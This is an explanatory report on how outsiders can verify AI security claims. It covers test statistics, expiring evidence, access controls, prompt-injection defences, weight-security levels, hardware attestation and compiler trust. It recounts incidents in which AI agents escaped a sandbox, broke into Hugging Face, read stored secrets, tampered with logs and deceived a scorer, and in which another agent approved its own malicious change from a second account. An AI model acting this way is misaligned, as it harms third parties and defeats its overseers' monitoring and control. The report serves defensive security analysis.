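The firm could pay for a second strict audit, and a pass would raise its confidence to about 99% if the auditors' mistakes were independent. It could instead set a daily limit on payments. If the limit cut the possible loss to $90,000, the threshold would fall to 90%, and the firm's existing strict audit would be enough. A control can therefore justify reliance without new evidence about the model.

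Kaur derives the same rule for releasing AI models by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of delaying a safe one. A regulator who considers the unsafe release 100 times as harmful needs to be about 99% confident that a model is safe before allowing its release.

The rule works with averages, so it suits only a firm that can absorb the loss. A firm that $190,000 would bankrupt should demand more than the rule requires. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A vendor that stands to lose one customer has a much lower threshold than a customer that stands to lose its savings, so the vendor may sincerely think the agent is ready when the customer should refuse it.

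### What a clean run of tests shows

Testers often finish without a successful attack, but the chance of success may still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit on that chance. If n independent attacks all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 failed attacks, the limit is about 1%.

If each attack had a 1% chance of working, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely. The probability that the true rate is below 1% also depends on the firm's prior, so it may not be 95%.

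If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Sending 100 emails costs a thief almost nothing, and the thief may not even need to reword them. Because a model's output is partly random, it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer when someone repeats it word for word, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found.

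Ruling out rarer failures takes far more testing. To rule out a success rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 trials with no successes. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions.

These calculations assume that every attack has the same chance of working and that none affects the next, but an attentive attacker learns from each failure. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to attack an email assistant, successful teams first failed an average of 89 to 506 times, depending on the defence, so a tester who gave up after 300 failures might have been close to success.

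Attackers also choose their emails instead of drawing them at random. If one phrasing in 10,000 fools the model every time, testers who draw 300 phrasings at random will miss it 97% of the time. An attacker who finds it will succeed every time, and other attackers can copy it.

Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many messages it contains. A tester who sends 100 emails, adjusting each based on the last, has one result, and a second result requires someone else to start from scratch. One campaign can still be strong evidence. If a team of testers would break into 90% of unsound systems and 10% of sound ones, its failure to break in multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. If the team would break into 85% of sound systems instead of 10%, the factor is only 1.5.

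Counting near-copies as independent tests also overstates the number of trials. Kaur gives a standard correction for tests that come in families, such as variations on one template. With 25 emails from each of 12 templates and a modest correlation within each family, the 300 emails carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. This raises the upper limit from 1% to roughly 3%.

The rule of three suits the model, whose replies vary, better than it suits the guard program, which should always give the same answer to the same input. Reading the guard program's code carefully is more useful than running another few hundred test payments.

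### How evidence expires

An audit describes the system the auditors examined, which may not be the one the firm is running. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists changes that can invalidate a well-supported claim, including a new model, an edited prompt, an updated software component, a change of settings and a newly discovered attack. Traditional assurance cases depend on a fairly stable product, stable evidence and people who manage the changes. But an AI agent may get a new model overnight, and some agents can alter the tests and logs used as evidence about them.

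If the vendor updates the agent monthly, and each update has a 3% chance of breaking sound controls, the firm's 93% confidence from the strict audit falls to about 65% after a year without new testing, which is close to its prior of 60%. This assumes that updates never repair unsound controls.

The firm can keep its security argument valid for longer by basing it on things that don't have to change when the vendor replaces the model. The case for the payment rule does this by relying on the bank, the guard program and the approved list. But a case for the mail rule that relies on the model's good judgment needs new evidence after every replacement.

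Evidence can also expire when nothing at the firm changes, because attackers get better. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Rob van der Veer, founder of an AI security project at the security community OWASP. He warned that people can use systems like Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in AI systems faster and at scale, often before the developers know of them. At the same meeting, Apostol Vassilev of NIST said that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, so nobody can solve AI security permanently.

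Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time it takes to recognise that old evidence no longer applies. An auditor could widen the agent's permissions or cut off part of its logs without warning, then time how long anyone takes to flag the affected claims. Dykstra presents this as part of a framework, not a finished method, but it seems sensible to ask vendors for this measurement, because a vendor that takes six months to notice such a change has been showing customers an out-of-date assurance case for all that time.

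Noticing also requires someone who understands the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers who are in a hurry and use AI tools to write their documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. They want anyone who approves a system to show that they can explain the argument, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

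### Whether AI can have a security meter

A reliable security score would make it much easier to justify trust in AI systems, but the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (May 2026) argues that we won't get one. Schneier recommended it as a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026).

The institute argues, in part, that AI benchmarks are broken even as measures of ability, because publishing a benchmark contaminates it and many benchmarks measure narrow performance. It cites UC Berkeley research showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could give near-perfect scores to a system that had completed no tasks.

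Security adds a further difficulty because it is a property of a whole system, so a score for the model alone could not reflect the guard program's effect. Gary McGraw, the institute's co-founder, also told Goldman that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks rather than how secure they are. A model can be excellent at finding flaws in software and still follow instructions in an email from a thief.

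The institute compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when the industry focused on one well-known type of bug, the buffer overflow, and on penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. Over the following decades, software engineers also began to analyze source code and whole designs, and eventually to measure how companies build software. The institute's example of such measurement is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). According to its publisher, Black Duck, it documents 128 security activities observed at more than 100 firms, without prescribing any of them.

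For AI, the institute recommends using good assurance processes to manage risk and cleaning up "WHAT piles", its name for the heaps of data that models learn from. It thinks a measurement movement like the one in software will probably work for AI too, but that it still will not produce a meter.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, is more optimistic about scores. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes its benchmark for jailbreaks. The main metric, the "Resilience Gap", is the difference between a model's safety performance under normal conditions and under attack. This could help a buyer compare two models on the same attacks. But a small gap can also mean that a model performs badly in both conditions, and the metric doesn't measure what the model has the power to do, such as move money out of a company's bank account.

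Kaur makes a good case that a clean benchmark result supports specific, limited claims, and that laboratories should state which ones. The institute is right that no meter exists for security, but it goes too far in saying that benchmarks "don't actually work." If one payment agent falls for one in ten injected emails and another falls for none in 300, the firm has learned something useful, even though a skilled attacker might still fool the second.

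The 93% from the strict audit is one firm's degree of belief, not an objective measurement, and a firm with a different prior or threat model would have a different one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on Bloomfield and Rushby's work, likewise holds that no single measurement can capture confidence in an assurance case.

Evidence about a vendor's processes needs the same scrutiny as a passed audit. Careless vendors can also run a security training course or write a threat model, so these activities are weak evidence that a vendor is careful. A careless vendor would find it harder to produce records showing that it found serious flaws in its own product and fixed them before customers noticed.

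## Access controls and how outsiders can verify them

The firm's case for the payment rule relied partly on the bank's list of everyone and everything with access to the account. The list is good evidence because the firm can read it in a few minutes and doesn't have to predict how a model will behave. It is part of an access control, which consists of a rule about who may do what with a resource and the means of enforcing it. Most access controls around an AI system are harder for an outsider to check, and a company can be wrong about its own, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

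### What access controls restrict

The payment agent needs controls on four things:

- who may copy the model weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the vendor's safeguards
- who may change the model, or the instructions and settings that go with it
- what data the agent may read, such as the whole mailbox or only the invoices folder
- what actions it may take, such as proposing a payment, making one or sending an email

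The firm can decide what the agent reads and does because the firm owns the mailbox and the bank account. The model's developer decides who may copy or change the model, and the firm usually has to take the developer's word for how well those restrictions work.

A control on one kind of access to a model may do nothing to limit the others. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was then on limited release. They had access to that model for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report. Nobody copied the weights, so even perfect protection against weight theft would not have kept the contractors out.

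Engineers build all these controls from the same few mechanisms, starting with identity. A system can't enforce a rule about who may do something unless it can tell who is asking. If the firm lets the agent log in as the chief accountant, setup is quick, but the agent gets all the accountant's permissions and the records don't show which of them did what. Grzelak and colleagues recommend "composite identities", which link an agent's action to the person the agent is acting for.

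Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. The payment agent, for example, needs to read invoices but not delete mail. Grzelak and colleagues propose giving an agent a short list of approved tools and blocking risky or irreversible operations, such as sending email, unless the user approves them. The same principle applies to a developer's staff and software, most of which don't need daily access to the model weights.

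Two-person approval prevents one bribed or careless employee from doing damage alone, but only if the approvers are two different people and the second looks at what they are approving. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave AI agents internet access for a security exercise. One agent proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to a public software project, then approved the change from a second account it controlled.

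Isolation confines a program to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with few or no outside connections. Grzelak and colleagues consider filters on a model's output a useful extra layer, but think the basic assurance comes from the sandbox's limits.

Without logging, people may never learn what happened. The commentator describes an Anthropic employee, whose AI use wasn't logged, giving an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without logs.

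Someone also has to read the log. Anthropic's automated monitors examined only 0.2% of one broad category of internal traffic, so a single harmful action there had about a 1 in 500 chance of being examined.

### What makes a control verifiable

An outsider can verify a control without taking the operator's word if it passes four tests:

1. The rule is precise enough that two inspectors would agree on whether an action broke it.
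2. Something outside the model enforces the rule.
3. The controlled party cannot alter the record of what happened.
4. Someone independent can inspect the rule, its enforcement and the record.

Suppose two vendors both promise that their agents won't pay strangers. One gives its agent the bank password and tells it not to pay strangers. The other withholds the password, and its agent can only propose payments to a guard program.

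The first vendor's rule is vague. If a supplier of ten years writes from a new address with new bank details, it is unclear whether the supplier counts as a stranger, and a thief can exploit that doubt. Checking the account number against an approved list avoids this problem.

The first agent also has to enforce its own rule, so an email that tricks it removes the protection too. The second agent may be just as easy to trick, but it has no permission that a thief could use to pay himself.

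A model's instructions can also be wrong about what it can access. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside tester's setup had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", and to verify the sandbox's settings before every test. The new wording is an improvement, but outsiders can verify only the settings check.

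If the firm asks the first agent whom it has paid, the answer comes from a model that a thief may have manipulated. The bank's statement is much better evidence because neither the agent nor the vendor can edit it. A log that the vendor can edit but the model can't is enough to catch a hijacked model, but it won't settle a dispute with the vendor, which may be the party the firm is worried about.

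Records can also fail without anyone tampering with them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. It later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. No single setting should be able to turn off both a control and the record of whether it is working.

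The firm can inspect the second vendor's control directly by reading the bank's access list and the guard program's code. With the first vendor, it can only test how the model behaves, and even if a few hundred tests find no failures, a thief who keeps trying might still find one.

To verify controls inside an AI company, an inspector needs access that customers don't have. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's.

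Even the second design can fail through an indirect route. If the agent can edit the approved list and mark invoices as confirmed, it can pay anyone, even though the bank's records still show that it has no access to the account. An inspector therefore has to check both the agent's own permissions and what it can get other programs and people to do for it. This is much more work than reading a list of permissions, and companies can easily overlook an indirect route.

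### Limiting the damage of prompt injection

The guard program stops a hijacked agent from paying an unknown account, but keeping confidential mail inside the firm is harder. For an attacker to steal mail by prompt injection, the agent has to read text that the attacker wrote, have access to confidential mail, and be able to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, but the payment agent uses all three in its ordinary work.

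The rule that an agent permanently loses its dangerous tools after reading untrusted text is too strict for this job. A less strict design splits the agent into two models. The first reads incoming mail but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with fixed fields such as supplier number, invoice number, amount and due date. The second has the tools but sees only the completed form. An instruction hidden in white text, such as "forward the merger file", can still fool the first model, but it can't reach the second because it isn't a valid entry for any field on the form.

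An ordinary program can check that each field has the right format. Grzelak and colleagues recommend such deterministic filters, which always treat the same input the same way, because engineers can test them separately from the model. They are more cautious about using a second AI model as a judge, since an attacker may be able to pass malicious text through the first model to the second.

The form blocks hidden commands, but a thief can still get the first model to enter a false amount, so the firm needs staff to confirm invoices anyway. The form also makes the agent less useful. If a supplier writes that half the order arrived broken and offers a choice between a refund and a replacement, no field fits and a person has to handle it.

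Another approach controls the flow of data. A program labels each piece of information by its source and blocks anything based on confidential mail from being sent to an outside address. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so once the agent has read a memo from the board, the program may have to treat all its later writing as confidential, including a harmless reply to a plumber. Starting a fresh session for every email reduces this problem, but the agent then can't use what it learned from one message to handle the next.

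The firm could also require a person to approve outgoing mail. If the agent sends 200 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on approvals and will probably stop reading the messages properly within a week. If the firm requires approval only for messages to new addresses, and there are ten of those a day, approvals take five minutes. However, this narrower check would miss messages to an attacker who has taken over a regular supplier's mailbox.

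AI companies have started to use models for this approval work. OpenAI's "auto-review" has a second model examine actions that need extra permissions before they run, and either block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on records of its own agents' attacks in July 2026, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. Catching most dangerous actions is a real gain when a model goes astray by accident, but it is less reassuring against a thief who can try again by sending another email.

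### RAND's security levels for model weights

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional criminals looking for an easy target
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
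- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the best such organisations

The report also identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. RAND has since extended the scale to algorithmic insights, which are the research ideas that make a model work well, and has identified 44 ways to steal them. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents.

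RAND's security levels describe the attackers a system should withstand, whereas the Common Criteria's assurance levels describe how rigorously an evaluator checked it. A company can therefore describe itself as SL3 without an outside check. Even the definition of SL5, the highest level, requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the most serious operations.

Published estimates put leading companies in the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, places them at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and noted that no company states its level publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology says current best practice falls short of SL5.

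Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it secures its model weights. In May 2025 it described protections aimed at non-state attackers, including two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth. According to one commentator, its August 2026 report lists ten controls and states that they cover cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. The report excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new, unknown attacks. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of security those attackers would require.

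The bandwidth limit is a good example of a precise rule enforced outside the model. It only slows the theft of model weights, but weights are very large files, so the delay can be long. If they take up one terabyte, which is 8 million megabits, and the network lets out 10 megabits a second, a thief would need 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, to copy them. The security team would have that long to notice, provided that the thief can't raise the limit or find another way out.

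Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version doesn't identify which six. It had a decent reason, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limit has a serious flaw.

Outsiders have examined some of Anthropic's other controls. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Such a test is better evidence than a list of controls, although this one covered monitoring, not protection of the weights from theft.

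Anthropic's stated ambitions go further than its current protections. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 safety policy recommends SL4 for the industry, along with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Including the chief executive matters because two-person approval does little if one boss can order both people to approve.

During 2026 the company also cut the number of staff and software accounts with standing access to the weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. On November 30 it announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A delay costs money,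 so it is some evidence that the company is serious, but it does not show that the controls work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

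OpenAI isolated the agents in a sandbox meant to give each one a working computer while controlling what it could reach. The agents had no direct internet access and were not allowed to communicate with one another. They could, however, use an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but its block on internet access held only as long as the agents couldn't get the package service to make connections for them.

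The first signs came in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on the package service. By late May they were also reaching the internet, and an internal OpenAI team saw an agent doing both. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the agents' improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

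A week later the agents' activity knocked out the package service, and responders found that someone had taken over its administration. The responders closed the routes they knew about and let the security tests resume on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Others in the company had the crucial facts by then, but those facts had not reached the people deciding whether to resume the tests.

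The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks after a team saw one reach the internet. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly the next day.

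OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that they were attacking a third party without authorisation. But OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitors, so the estimate is much better evidence of how well they would catch this attack than of how well they would catch a new one.

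The agents' own records were unreliable too. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce an answer for any task before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and most of their effort went into convincing the scorer that they had found the answers legitimately. The investigators told Forlini (2026) that this effort included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions" (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

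Inside OpenAI, the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An attacker who uses such credentials may be able to turn the tool off. The most trustworthy records of the attack were therefore those the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's own investigation supplied some independent evidence. OpenAI compared those findings with its own and confirmed that its agents were responsible.

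Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, when OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. OpenAI did not publish its full technical report until August 26. Forlini observed that it left out the prompt researchers had given the agents, which makes it harder to judge how clearly the agents were told what was off limits.

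OpenAI also concedes slightly different things in its two accounts from that day. The blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says "could have".

Laws requiring disclosure might not have helped much. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. The research model that did most of the damage never reached that stage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a legal duty to publish what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

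Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment.

Both companies responded by adding layers of security. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two sets of network restrictions, and bars that code from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It has also extended its reasoning monitors to all tests and reinforcement learning runs in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools. If two barriers each fail against one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail against only one in 10,000. But if both rely on the same package service, a single flaw in that service can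 defeat both, and the second barrier adds almost no protection.

OpenAI also found that giving the models the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could cut their tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its investigators counted this among the protections missing from the tests. However, this protection leaves the models' underlying permissions unchanged. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and an attack may need only one agent that finds a way in and shares it.

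Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider could check whether they follow this rule by setting off a realistic alarm without warning and timing the response. The drill should take place during an expensive run that the company badly wants to finish, because on June 27 the alarm worked and staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue.

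## Hardware and cryptographic proof of what a system runs

The firm can read the bank's access list, but the payment agent's model runs in a data centre the firm will never visit. The vendor may promise that the server runs the agreed version of the agent, keeps no copies of the mail and lets no employee look inside. Two techniques let the firm's own computer check parts of that promise. In remote attestation, a chip in the server signs a statement about the software the server is running, giving the firm a record that the operator should not be able to alter. A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer.

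### Remote attestation step by step

Encryption protects mail in transit and on disk. But a model needs readable text, so a server normally decrypts the mail first, and anyone who controls the server can then read it too. Confidential computing addresses this by having the processor run the program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and keep out the rest of the machine, including the administrators' software.

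The firm still needs to know that this protection is on and which program is inside. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the internet engineers' standard vocabulary for such a check. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do. Here the vendor's server is the attester, and the firm's computer can be both verifier and relying party. A typical check has five steps:

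1. The server measures its software as it starts. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Code built into the hardware measures the first program to load, which measures the next one before starting it, and so on.
2. The protected program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only that program can decrypt it.
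3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, a hash of the public key, and a random number that the firm's computer has just sent. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
4. The firm's computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with published values.
5. If everything matches, the firm's computer encrypts the mail so that only the protected program can read it, and sends it.

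The mail leaves only after the check succeeds. The check can also run at every new connection, which would suit the continuous verification that the highest proposed audit levels call for.

### Public logs of software builds

The fourth step needs a list of acceptable measurements. If the vendor sent each customer a private list, it could add the measurement of a spying version of the software to one customer's list. Publishing the measurements in a public log makes this much harder.

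Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, is a well-documented example. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a log of software releases from which the company cannot remove entries undetected. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. To run a build that spies on users, Apple would have to list it in the log, where researchers could find it.

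The log does more to deter abuse than to prevent it. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. A bad build could therefore run for almost three months before an outsider could inspect it.

Apple also left out tools that would let its staff get around the protections. The servers have no remote shell, through which an administrator could type commands, and no general-purpose logging. They encrypt their data storage with a random key that changes at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

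### Newer services

Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. It uses AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps the log and signs each entry. This separation is useful because Meta can't list a new build on its own. But Meta says the log lacks a Merkle tree, a structure that helps outsiders prove that nobody has rewritten a log's history, so users have to place more trust in Cloudflare.

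Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps private its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model). The log holds fingerprints of both, so a researcher can tell that Meta has changed the model, but not what the new one does differently.

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs on Google's own AI chips. The security company NCC Group reviewed it and found that a timing flaw in a relay could unmask users under certain conditions, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would hide the signal. NCC Group also concluded that the design protected data from outsiders unless Google, as a whole organisation, decided otherwise. The design therefore protects against one dishonest employee, but not against a decision by the company's leaders.

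In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation for the components most able to leak user data depends on at least two independent vendors. A forger would then have to defeat both. This improves on the original design, since Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. However, Apple alone still approves the software, and each added supplier's components could contain flaws.

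### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement covers only what the designers chose to measure. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of them.

The system loaded some settings after the chip took its measurement. A malicious employee could have used one of these settings to load extra code that copied every message to a secret server, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. The system also trusted an unmeasured description of the server's hardware. An attacker who controlled the host machine could have added fake devices to this description to read protected memory.

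The reports also lacked the random number from step 3, so an attacker who broke into one protected server could have kept its report and keys and used them indefinitely to pose as Meta. Meta fixed these flaws before launch. Of the 28 problems, it resolved 16 fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed, giving written reasons.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe traffic between processor and memory, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier.

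Some of the stolen keys sign attestation reports, and they came from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a false report for a server with no protection. The researchers also showed that they could use stolen keys to get around NVIDIA's protections for AI workloads.

AMD said it planned no fix for attacks that intercept the memory bus. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) places physical attacks outside the technology's threat model. That is reasonable if a firm relying on the technology worries about hackers in another country, but much less reassuring if it worries about the vendor or its hosting company, whose staff have physical access to the server.

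Meta notes that AMD also excludes some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. Meta also says the NVIDIA chips it uses do not encrypt their own memory or the links between chips. It relies partly on ordinary data-centre security and on the difficulty of tapping such fast links.

Apple includes attackers with physical access in its threat model. It photographs components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. Users rely on audits to confirm much of this, because a chip's attestation cannot verify how the chip was delivered. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the company's controls over preparing these servers for service.

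Apple also tries to stop anyone from steering a chosen user's requests to a compromised server. An outside relay hides the user's network address, and the system that assigns servers doesn't receive the user's identity. This prevents targeting, but some users will still reach a compromised server by chance. If one server in 1,000 were compromised and each request went to a random server, a user who made 700 requests would have about an even chance of reaching that server at least once.

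### Approved code can still do harm

Attestation shows which code a server is running, but that code may still be dishonest or have a bug. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of Apple's service for authenticating photographs. They wrote two versions of the server program and approved both in their own log. Both versions passed attestation and returned identical copies of 27 test photographs.

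The second version also kept a gradient for each photograph, the numbers a training program would use to adjust a model in response to the picture. Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel image almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of this data. They did not test Apple's real servers and do not accuse Apple of training on photographs.

With a real log, researchers could open the second program's published build and find the code that keeps the gradient, but the user's privacy would then depend on a researcher looking in time and understanding the code. A server without lasting storage or an open route to the internet would also have trouble keeping the gradient.

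Inspection can find problems. An outside researcher earned $150,000 for reporting a flaw that might have let attackers redirect internal data from Apple's servers, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. Before Apple fixed it in a later release, a server with the flaw could have passed attestation because the flaw was part of the approved software.

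*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) shows why inspection is hard. Apple publishes only part of the source code and removes the names that would help a reader follow the compiled programs. The researchers also found that the live service behaved differently from its documentation. It accepted "one-time" access tokens up to five times and seemed to skip a signature check that appears in the published source. These lapses concern who may use the service and didn't expose anyone's messages, but someone who had only read the source would have missed them.

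Attestation could solve the problem of a vendor replacing the payment agent's model overnight. If the measurement covers the model weights, the firm's computer can refuse to connect to a new version until someone has tested it. Attestation cannot stop a thief's email from manipulating the version the firm approved.

Meta's system deliberately includes an opening of this kind. When web search is on, the model can write search queries that leave the protected area as plain text. Meta limits these to five per user prompt and 100 characters each, partly because of prompt injection. The resulting 500 characters are too few to leak a whole mailbox but enough to leak a password.

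### Thompson's compiler and the replies to it

The chip measures the binary, so even a perfect review of the source code can't show that the binary was built from that source. Reproducible builds help with this. If the same source and tools always produce exactly the same binary, outsiders can compile the source themselves and compare fingerprints. *They don't care about this* (2026) examined 115 projects that use trusted execution environments and interviewed 12 developers. It found that reproducible builds were still the exception.

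The compiler attack that Singer and Bishop retell comes from Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, and it shows why matching builds may not be enough to establish that a program is safe. If ten people rebuild the login program from clean source with the doctored compiler, they will get identical binaries that all accept Thompson's secret password. Rebuilding the compiler first doesn't help, because the doctored compiler inserts the same attack into the new one. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not create themselves, and warned that a similar attack could be hidden at lower levels, even in hardware.

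David A. Wheeler developed a partial defense against Thompson's trick called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a programmer suspects that compiler A has been tampered with but has its source code. The programmer first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result should behave like an untampered copy of A, although its machine code differs because T generated it. The programmer then uses this copy to compile A's source again. If A is untampered and the build is reproducible, the final binary should match A bit for bit. A match rules out Thompson's trick unless T contains it too, and an attacker would find it hard to plant the same trick in two unrelated compilers.

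Another reply is to start from a program of a few hundred bytes, small enough for a person to check by hand, and use it to build a slightly larger tool, then a larger one, and so on up to a full compiler. Both methods still depend on the hardware that runs them, and neither catches a backdoor in the source code.

Arko and Asad (2026) describe a more convenient check in *Kettle*. Their company's system compiles software inside a trusted execution environment, and the chip signs a record of the source, tools and finished binary. Customers don't have to repeat the build, but they have to trust the chip maker. The record identifies the compiler but doesn't show that it is free of backdoors, so Thompson's attack would still work.

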